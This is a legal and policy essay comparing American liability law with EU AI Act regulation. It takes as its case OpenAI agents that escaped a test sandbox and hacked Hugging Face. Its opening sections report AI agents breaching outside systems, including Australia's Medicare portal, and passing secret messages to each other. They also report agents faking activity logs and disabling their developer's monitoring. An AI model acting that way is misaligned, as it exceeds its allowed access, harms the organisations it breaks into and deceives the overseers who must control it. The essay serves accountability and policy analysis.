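Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Neither courts nor regulators discovered it. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, and researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account.

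OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also investigated. It found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Anthropic disclosed a similar failure that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that one of the company's Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

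Hugging Face caught its intruder and told the public within days, but another incident took much longer to emerge. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A victim that does not notice a breach depends on the developer to notice and report it.

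### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way.

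Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition covers the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The way it happened showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

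When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about faked logs makes deception easier to establish. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, although KQED understood the law to exclude this kind of evaluation. The third condition is the hardest to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

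A company may also need a long investigation to find out whether an incident meets these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that this defeats the purpose of reporting, which is to give officials the information to judge how serious an incident is.

Even if OpenAI had to report the attack, the public might have learned little. SB 53 requires hardly more than a date and a short summary, and the report goes to a state office. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED points out that no comparable public disclosure rule covers a developer whose model does the hacking.

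*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the attack.

### The American lawsuits

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A company that hosts other developers' models may have more to lose from a lawsuit than from a limited breach.

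Hugging Face might also have struggled to win damages for negligence. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, but forces the owner to spend money on investigation and protection. Computer crime law might forbid a person to do this, but ordinary tort law offers no compensation. He proposes a broader duty of care to fill gaps like this.

On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first reported lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer access law, either knowingly or through "willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It wants a court order to prevent similar attacks. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents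 hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

LASST was not the victim, so it has to show that it can sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the attack. This claim is plausible because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST may find it harder to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in, because the company had tried to keep the models offline.

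State officials had an advantage over LASST because they could demand information before suing. A coalition of 15 states called on OpenAI to explain itself, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights the whole community shares.

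During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

The California Attorney General's investigation obtained much less detail. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that he has sued, he can seek the rest through discovery, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over.

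OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the penalties.

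### The European investigation

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic on 14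 October.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

The AI Office asked both companies about their incidents, whereas the American lawsuits over the attacks name only OpenAI. Official supervision has an advantage here because officials can compare how several developers contain their models. But the Commission has not published the replies, so by early December the public had learned more from California's case.

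### Does the AI Act cover models still in testing?

The Commission may have to show that the AI Act applies before it can fine either company. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc reports that this exemption led legal experts to question in October whether the Act covered these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

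The Commission has a good argument from the wording of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from *developing* a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI could reply that it had designed a closed test and never chose to run one in the real world.

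The Act might also apply differently to the two OpenAI models. OpenAI described one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as an "even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe, the exemption would be harder to invoke for that model. The Commission's case is weaker for a model that a developer never releases, because the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that put models on the market. This gap is significant because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

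The companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot penalise it for an attack in July.

American negligence law avoids the question of whether a model was still in testing, because it also covers models that nobody has sold.

### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

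A company that investigates its own products creates evidence that its opponents can use. Ramakrishnan explains that an internal study may help victims prove that the product hurt them. It may also prove that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A careful study can help show that the company took reasonable care, but the company cannot be sure a jury will agree.

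Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot has worsened eating disorders among teenagers. Claims over past injuries total $20 million, but the victims have little evidence and only a 10% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $2 million. A study would cost $1 million. If it confirmed the problem, the victims' chance of winning would rise to 60%, and the court might add $10 million in punitive damages if they won. The developer would then expect to pay $19 million, including the cost of the study. Unless the study would save it at least $17 million in other ways, such as by preventing future claims, the developer is financially better off not running it.

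Other manufacturers face similar incentives, but regulators make many of them test their products anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because the United States has no comparable testing regime for it and because society relies heavily on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands.

He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence of carelessness could still increase the damages, and victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury. Strict liability could even encourage a developer to publish a model's weights. If a criminal hacks a hospital using a model on the developer's servers, investigators may be able to identify the model from the logs. If the criminal runs a copy on his own computer, the hospital may never find out which model he used. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury would find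 the decision to publish careless.

### What OpenAI's experience suggests

OpenAI's opponents have drawn heavily on its own admissions. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October cited them when discussing the Hugging Face attack. Boone notes that Bonta also used two later publications. In one, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could disable its monitoring. In the other, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is risky.

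Yet the threat of liability did not stop OpenAI from publishing. Families had been suing it since 2025 and Florida since June 2026, but it still released its report on the attack in August. It published its findings about disabled monitoring in October, after the LASST suit and California's subpoena.

But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent about the attack itself. The incidents OpenAI did not publish are a better test of Ramakrishnan's theory. The gap between 27 and more than 80 fits his prediction but does not prove that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation. We also cannot know how many studies developers have decided not to run.

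Lawsuits can also reveal what companies would prefer to hide, as the tobacco cases did. Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability because claimants who must prove carelessness investigate more thoroughly. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants would investigate thoroughly under strict liability too, since juries award more when a company has behaved badly. He cites *Raine*, in which the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

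The family made its first allegations before discovery began, so they are evidence that claimants look for signs of carelessness, but not that discovery has uncovered any in an AI case. Claimants may also struggle to understand the files they obtain. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study unreleased models. Regulators who hire outside experts will have the same problem.

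Liability gives claimants' lawyers more reason to search a company's files, but it also gives the company more reason to keep damaging evidence out of them. Discovery is therefore most useful when a company has to investigate for a reason other than liability, such as a legal duty to test.

### Do fines have the same effect?

A company that reports its own mistake to a regulator may give the regulator the evidence to fine it. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion expects a €50 million fine if it reports an incident. If it conceals the incident, it has a 5% chance of being caught and paying the AI Act's maximum of 3% of revenue, or €600 million. Concealment costs it €30 million on average, so it doesn't report. Reporting would become cheaper if the regulator cut the fine to €20 million for companies that come forward, or doubled the chance of catching those that don't.

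Regulators can push companies to find and report AI failures in ways that ordinary liability cannot. They can punish a company for not reporting a failure, separately from the original mistake, and reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. They can also require testing, so that a company commits an offence if it avoids gathering evidence of failures. A court in an injury case, by contrast, has to compensate the victim in full, however honest the company was.

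Mandatory reporting works only if the penalties for failing to report are large enough. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection were 5%, failing to report one incident would cost a developer at most $50,000 on average. That is much less than the developer might lose in court if reporting the incident led to a lawsuit.

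### Getting developers to investigate and report

Mandatory incident reporting is the most direct remedy. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. The duty would also cover unreleased models. Companies could send a short notice first and a full report once they contained the problem. An agency would update the definition of an incident as the technology changed and have the power to investigate when a report left questions unanswered.

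They also want minimum standards for risk assessment. If a company has to report only what its tests reveal, it has a reason to test badly. An agency that receives good reports then has to share them with people who can act on them, including officials in other countries.

The European Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, a stricter standard than the American state laws set. But a duty to report within days of discovering an incident does not help if the developer takes weeks to notice it. Reporting rules therefore need to include a duty to monitor models during testing.

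Protected disclosure would make it less risky to report failures honestly. In American aviation, for example, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Congress also bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts.

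A similar rule for AI could keep an incident report out of court while leaving the logs and test results open to discovery. Protecting the logs and test results too would make it much harder for victims to prove their claims. The rule would also have to stop companies from gaining immunity by reporting everything they feared a claimant might find.

Employees can reveal what their company does not report, but only if they are safe from retaliation. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which workers qualify for its whistleblower protection. A contractor or junior engineer may be the first to notice that an AI agent has escaped, so protection limited to a few senior safety staff would leave out many potential witnesses.

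Independent investigators could check what a developer reports. METR's account of the faked logs shows how useful they can be, but investigators who rely on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. A law that guaranteed them access would reduce that pressure. Paying them from a common fund, rather than letting each developer choose and pay its own investigator, would also help.

Ramakrishnan suggests using liability to encourage investigation. A developer that lost an injury case would pay extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable.

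These penalties would have to be very large. In the eating disorder example, a developer that avoids the study has only a 10% chance of losing in court. The extra damages would have to reach $170 million, on top of the original $20 million, before avoiding the study cost as much on average as doing it and paying for the lawsuits it would help victims win. Legislators could reduce that figure by banning punitive damages against companies that investigate and disclose promptly.

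Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid evidence. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In the example, a regulator could order the $1 million study, but only if it knew enough to suspect a problem.

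## Which system keeps pace with AI?

A reporting duty written for last year's AI can miss this year's failures, as the argument over SB 53's definition of an incident showed. Whether a legal system keeps up depends on six things:

- **Speed:** how long it takes to produce a first binding rule
- **Reach:** whether the law covers uses that nobody foresaw
- **Expertise:** whether the people who decide understand the technology
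- **Correction:** how easily they can fix a mistake
- **Consistency:** whether the same conduct has the same legal result in different places
- **Predictability:** whether a company can tell in advance what the law requires

These aims can conflict. For example, a broad duty to take reasonable care covers inventions nobody foresaw, but it leaves companies unsure what counts as reasonable.

### Two timelines

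The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for products such as medical devices.

As the deadline approached, the technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an "omnibus" that amends several laws at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The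 duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

| Date | European AI law | American chatbot cases | A recent OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2021** | Commission proposes the AI Act | None | GPT-3 |
| **October 2024** | Act in force, but no duties apply yet | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | GPT-4o |
| **May 2025** | First bans apply | Judge Conway lets most of *Garcia* proceed | GPT-4.5 |
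| **August 2025** | Duties begin for general-purpose models | The Raine family sues OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| **January 2026** | Lawmakers negotiate the omnibus | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | GPT-5.2 |
| **July 2026** | Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | Families file more suits over GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |

American courts first ruled on a chatbot injury seven months after Garcia sued. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) found no other substantive ruling by late October 2026 among the cases he could read on federal dockets or the websites of attorneys general. His survey does not cover the coordinated state-court cases in San Francisco, which were still open in December.

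Between the filing of *Garcia* and its settlement, OpenAI alone released GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The lawsuits over ChatGPT are further behind. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder sued over GPT-4o in July 2026. OpenAI had released that model more than two years earlier and removed it from ChatGPT in February.

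Which system looks faster depends on the starting date. From the first proposal, the EU will have taken six years and seven months to regulate a hiring tool. But counting from the release of ChatGPT, Conway's ruling came after about 30 months and the EU's duties for general-purpose models after 32. Conway's ruling did not bind any other court, while the EU's duties covered every developer that brought a new model to the EU market. However, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking those duties until a year later.

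China was much faster than either. Its regulators issued binding rules for public chatbots less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. They did not need a parliament's approval, and no Chinese court could strike the rules down. Europe's slowness therefore comes largely from the checks on its lawmakers rather than from regulation itself.

### Why courts can start at once

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run a building's heating, and the agent saves money by switching it off during a cold snap. The pipes burst and flood a tenant's flat. The tenant has a claim even if no legislator foresaw this, because the landlord already owed her a duty of reasonable care. A court can decide whether a careful landlord would have set a minimum temperature.

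Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles are the best tools for governing new technology. He describes a pattern going back to the printing press, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it too early. Early rules can lock in the designs that existed when legislators wrote them and protect the large companies that can afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state, and its rival Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

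The Mississippi law is evidence only against one way of writing a rule, since an exemption for small platforms might have avoided the problem. But the European list of high-risk uses illustrates Dickinson's point about foresight. None of its eight areas covers companion chatbots, yet Garcia could sue over one under decades-old law.

Lawsuits also give judges a narrower question than legislators face. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) uses the copyright suits against AI developers as an example. A judge has to decide only whether a company copied particular passages and had a legal excuse, and does not have to predict whether AI will replace writers. A lawsuit can also put a problem on the political agenda. One of the artists who sued the image-generator company Stability AI testified before a Senate subcommittee while her case was pending.

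General principles have limits, however. Courts often reject privacy claims when plaintiffs cannot show a concrete injury. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the privacy claims in a suit against GitHub, the software-hosting company, because the programmers who sued had not identified the sensitive information at issue.

Even when someone is physically injured, it can be unclear whether an AI company owed them a duty of care. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The reasonable care standard applies to new technology immediately, but only if the company owes a duty of care.

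### One odd case can shape the law

Solow-Niederman worries mainly that judges make general rules from unrepresentative disputes. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI and included an AI-generated picture of footballers in its complaint. One player's leg bends unnaturally, the two men's arms merge, and a blurred version of Getty's watermark appears on the image. These details make the copying look crude, but most of them have little to do with whether it was illegal. A judge influenced by the ugly picture might write a rule that also covers image generators whose output looks nothing like the originals.

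Later judges may follow an early ruling on AI even if their own cases differ. In 1997, for example, a US federal appeals court interpreted Section 230, the internet platform immunity law, in a case about an anonymous prank on AOL. Courts still largely follow that interpretation.

In 2024 Solow-Niederman feared that *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* might have the same effect on AI. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, had sued Ross, a start-up, for using its case summaries to train a legal search engine. The search engine did not generate text, so a broad ruling could have settled questions about chatbots that nobody had argued.

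Her fear has not come true so far. In February 2025 the judge rejected Ross's defence that its copying was "fair use", but noted that the case did not involve generative AI. That June, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted fair use defences for training chatbots on books. Neither treated the Ross ruling as decisive, and they disagreed about how much the effect on authors' sales should matter. The judges avoided setting one bad precedent, but developers now have three lines of reasoning to consider.

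The Ross case was also slow. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, Ross shut down early the next year, and the ruling came four years after that.

Solow-Niederman examined 14 lawsuits over generative AI filed by October 2023. Most were in one federal district in Northern California, and many plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies. She recommends more lawsuits, from a wider range of people and places, so that no single case dominates. By contrast, one judge is managing many families' claims in the San Francisco proceeding over ChatGPT. This saves money and avoids contradictory rulings, but it gives that judge's early decisions a great deal of weight.

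Her remedy also has a drawback. More courts would test more ideas, but companies would face more conflicting rulings while they waited for higher courts to choose between them.

### Expertise, inconsistency and cost

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, accepts that negligence law adapts well to new products. But in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that relying on it for AI is premature because nobody yet agrees on what a careful developer does. Judges without technical training could shape the industry by accident, and he doubts that state attorneys general have the necessary expertise either.

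American courts can learn about AI from experts. Each side can call its own, and a federal judge can appoint a neutral one, though judges rarely do. Neither side has any reason to hire a balanced expert, so a jury often has to choose between two opposing ones.

Frazier also worries about fifty states making different rules. Legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills when he wrote in June 2025, and a start-up cannot afford a lawyer for every state. He supported a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives had passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Herbosch, *Beyond the False Dichotomy*).

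Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to the "casino dynamics" of tort law, in which a few people win large sums and many get little. He adds that courts created modern product liability law, and legislators voted on almost none of it. Judges applied strict liability to badly designed products for decades, until an influential guide for judges in 1998 recommended something closer to negligence. Correcting a judge-made rule can therefore take a generation.

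Ball suggests that companies using AI agents could instead agree on who pays for harm in contracts that AI systems negotiate for them. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones, and the terms could change whenever the developer released a new model. This would keep pace with the technology better than courts would. But a neighbour whose ceiling collapses because of someone else's AI agent has not signed a contract. Ball would let the contracts provide for such people, so the companies that signed them would decide how much compensation the injured received.

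The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* mainly argues that litigation is too expensive. The free-market think tank says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort spending goes to lawyers and administration. That looks high, because the share was 58 cents even in the asbestos litigation that RAND studied. The paper's stronger argument is that by the time appeals produce a precedent, developers may have stopped selling the kind of system it concerns.

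### Weil's reply

Replying to Frazier, Gabriel Weil agrees that officials lack expertise in AI, but he thinks this is a reason to prefer liability, because it lets the developer choose the precautions.

Weil also thinks Frazier exaggerates the differences between states. The elements of negligence are roughly the same in every state. Strict liability would leave even less room for variation, because a company would have the same reason to make its product safe everywhere and would not have to comply with fifty different standards of care. He accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability law.

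Strict liability is a good answer to the worry that developers would face different rules in each of the fifty states, but courts would still need expertise. A jury would still have to decide whether a chatbot caused a person's psychosis, or whether a developer's model wrote the code that damaged a hospital's records. States also differ on how much a victim can recover and on who pays when one defendant is bankrupt, so the same accident could cost a developer far more in one state than in another. Legislatures have mostly not passed strict liability laws for AI, and the families suing OpenAI for negligence still have to persuade jurors about what a careful developer would have done.

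### What regulators do better

Regulators can impose a duty on a whole industry on one date, whereas a court has to wait for a dispute and can then order only the defendant to change. Since 2 August 2026, companies launching AI systems in the EU that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The omnibus that amended the EU AI Act did not postpone its transparency duties in general, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Companies with older systems got four extra months, until 2 December. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

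A court seems unlikely to achieve this. A plaintiff would have to show that an unmarked image had injured them, and winning against one developer would not give its competitors a common technical format.

Regulators can also hire specialists and compare what different companies tell them. The AI Office used outside experts to write the Code of Practice, though it has few staff of its own. In the omnibus, the European Union told the Commission to give the Office enough permanent technical staff, which suggests lawmakers thought it had too few.

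European rules are the same in all 27 countries, but enforcement may not be. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban on sexual deepfakes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The omnibus partly solves this by putting the Commission in charge of AI built into the largest online platforms. The Commission can act against a chatbot built into X even if Belgium cannot, but action against a small "nudification" app operating from Brussels would still depend on Belgian authorities.

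### How regulators fall behind

American agencies are slow partly because they expect to be sued. Dickinson describes "ossification", in which changing a rule involves so many procedures and legal risks that officials stop updating it. They may then rely on informal guidance and individual enforcement cases, which are faster but harder for the public to influence. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that applies an old law to AI is more likely to lose in court.

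EU legislators set a date for the high-risk rules before they knew whether the standards would be ready, and the standards bodies were late. Nobody struck down the rules, but the EU postponed them, explaining in the omnibus that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much. A company that had gambled on a delay saved money, while a competitor that had spent heavily to comply on time gained nothing.

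Rules can also preserve an outdated view of the technology, as the AI Act's original classification by purpose did. The computing threshold for the most capable models has a similar weakness because it counts only the calculations used in training. Developers have since found that letting a model compute for longer after someone asks a question can also improve its answers. The Commission can at least change the threshold without a new law.

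Another example is the definition of "safety components", the parts of a product that can make an AI system high-risk. It was originally so unclear that it could have covered functions that only add convenience. The omnibus limits it to parts meant to prevent danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

The omnibus also treats software a little too much like lifts and toys. A company that has sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them, until it changes the design significantly. Suppose the company behind the supermarket's hiring tool discovers in 2028 that the tool marks down people with career gaps. Redesigning it would mean complying with all the high-risk duties, so the company might prefer to leave the bias alone. A rule about AI should not reward a company for never improving its product, even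 if discrimination law and customers' complaints would push it to fix the bias.

### How quickly can lawmakers fix a gap?

The ban on sexual deepfakes is the best test so far of how the EU responds to a use of AI it had not covered. In January 2026, X's chatbot Grok caused an international outcry after users generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Lawmakers added a ban to the omnibus, which was already under negotiation. The ban applied from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), about 11 months after the scandal.

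Eleven months is quick for a law that covers 27 countries, but lawmakers were lucky that a suitable bill was already in progress. X had also blocked the feature within weeks, under public pressure. The ban will matter more for apps whose owners do not care about their reputation.

The omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, which shows that the EU can correct a statute quickly when most governments and the main parties want the same thing. However, the easiest correction to agree on was a delay. Lawmakers also weakened a duty, in effect since February 2025, that required companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding.

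A court can respond faster in a single case. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days if someone shows that they will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The order would bind one company, and the judge would have to reconsider it soon afterwards.

### Design may matter more than the choice of system

Chinese and European regulators issued their first binding rules for chatbots about two years apart, while Europe's rules and the first American ruling came about two months apart. This comparison is rough, but timing can vary as much within each system as between them. Four features seem to help a law keep up.

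Broad standards can keep pace with AI when officials can update the guidance on how to meet them. Under the new European ban, developers are expected to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against sexual deepfakes. According to the European Union, what counts as adequate depends on the current state of the art. A filter that complies in 2026 may therefore fall short of the legal standard in 2029, even if the Act hasn't been amended. This is very close to how negligence works, except that officials can enforce the standard before anyone sues.

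Officials can use guidance to tell companies what a broad standard means for the time being. The Code of Practice does this for the most capable models, and officials can revise it more easily than the Act. But the European Union notes in the omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect, so a developer that follows one has less certainty than a manufacturer that follows an official technical standard. Dickinson would add that guidance lets officials make policy with less public scrutiny.

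Rules keep pace with AI better when they place duties on companies as well as on models. A rule about GPT-4o would have become much less useful when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT. A rule that OpenAI must test every new model for its effect on suicidal users, record the results and name someone responsible would still apply to later models. The Code takes this approach by requiring each developer to have a safety framework. Courts can also take it by ordering a company to change how it tests its products.

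Herbosch recommends a small number of procedural duties of this kind, such as keeping good records, and would attach them to existing fields of law instead of building a separate regime for AI. Records make an ordinary negligence or discrimination claim easier to prove, whatever kind of AI is involved. He thinks this would achieve most of the benefit with little harm to innovation. Frazier's warning about "accountability theatre" applies here, because companies can produce documents without making anything safer. Procedural duties therefore need an inspector or an opposing lawyer to read the documents.

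The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Regular review makes outdated rules harder to overlook. But it did not lead officials to anticipate the Grok scandal, and lawmakers acted only afterward. Reviews would probably work better if officials had to examine recent incidents and publish their reasons for leaving the rules unchanged. Common law has no equivalent, because judges can reconsider a precedent only when someone brings a suitable case.

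**Emergency powers.** In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after giving users more information and control and adding an age check. The authority already had a broad standard and an emergency power under a privacy law that predated ChatGPT, so it could act about two years before the first American ruling.

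Officials can misuse such a power or misjudge a risk. Making each order expire after a few weeks unless officials justify it, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would limit the damage. An order would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

### Rating the two systems

The ratings below are judgments comparing American tort litigation with regulation under the European Union's AI Act, as both stood in early December 2026.

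| | Adversarial system | Regulatory system |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | **Mixed.** The duty of care applied at once, but the only substantive ruling Moen found came 30 months after ChatGPT and binds no other court. | **Mixed.** Duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT, but those for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027. |
| **Reach** | **Strong for physical injury, weak otherwise.** Garcia could sue over a companion chatbot under old law, but courts often reject privacy and purely financial claims. | **Mixed.** The high-risk list leaves out companion chatbots, and lawmakers needed 11 months to ban sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal. |
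| **Expertise** | **Weak.** Jurors have to choose between experts whom the two sides have hired. Strict liability would reduce this problem but not remove it. | **Moderate.** The AI Office employs specialists, but it has few of them, and the expert standards bodies were late. |
| **Correction** | **Mixed.** A judge can distinguish an earlier case at once, as in the copyright suits, but a bad precedent can last for decades. | **Moderate.** The omnibus took eight months, though its main correction was a delay. |
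| **Consistency** | **Mixed.** States share the basic rules of negligence, but Bernard and Hendrix count eight nearly identical state suits against OpenAI that different courts will decide. | **Moderate.** One text covers 27 countries, but at least three were not ready to enforce the newest ban. |
| **Predictability** | **Weak.** OpenAI is still disputing whether it had any duty to warn of a shooting. | **Moderate.** The duties are in writing, but lawmakers did not finally approve the new high-risk dates until June 2026, weeks before the old deadline. |

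## Can either system govern harm too large to compensate?

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so a developer with $5 billion in assets has the same financial reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster as a $5 billion one. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that no one could sue over human extinction, and that the courts might not be working after a lesser catastrophe.

Regulators can act before a disaster, but they then have to judge a danger that has never materialised.

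### Three safety programmes

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected loss to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
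| **Basic** | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| **Advanced** | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| **Comprehensive** | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

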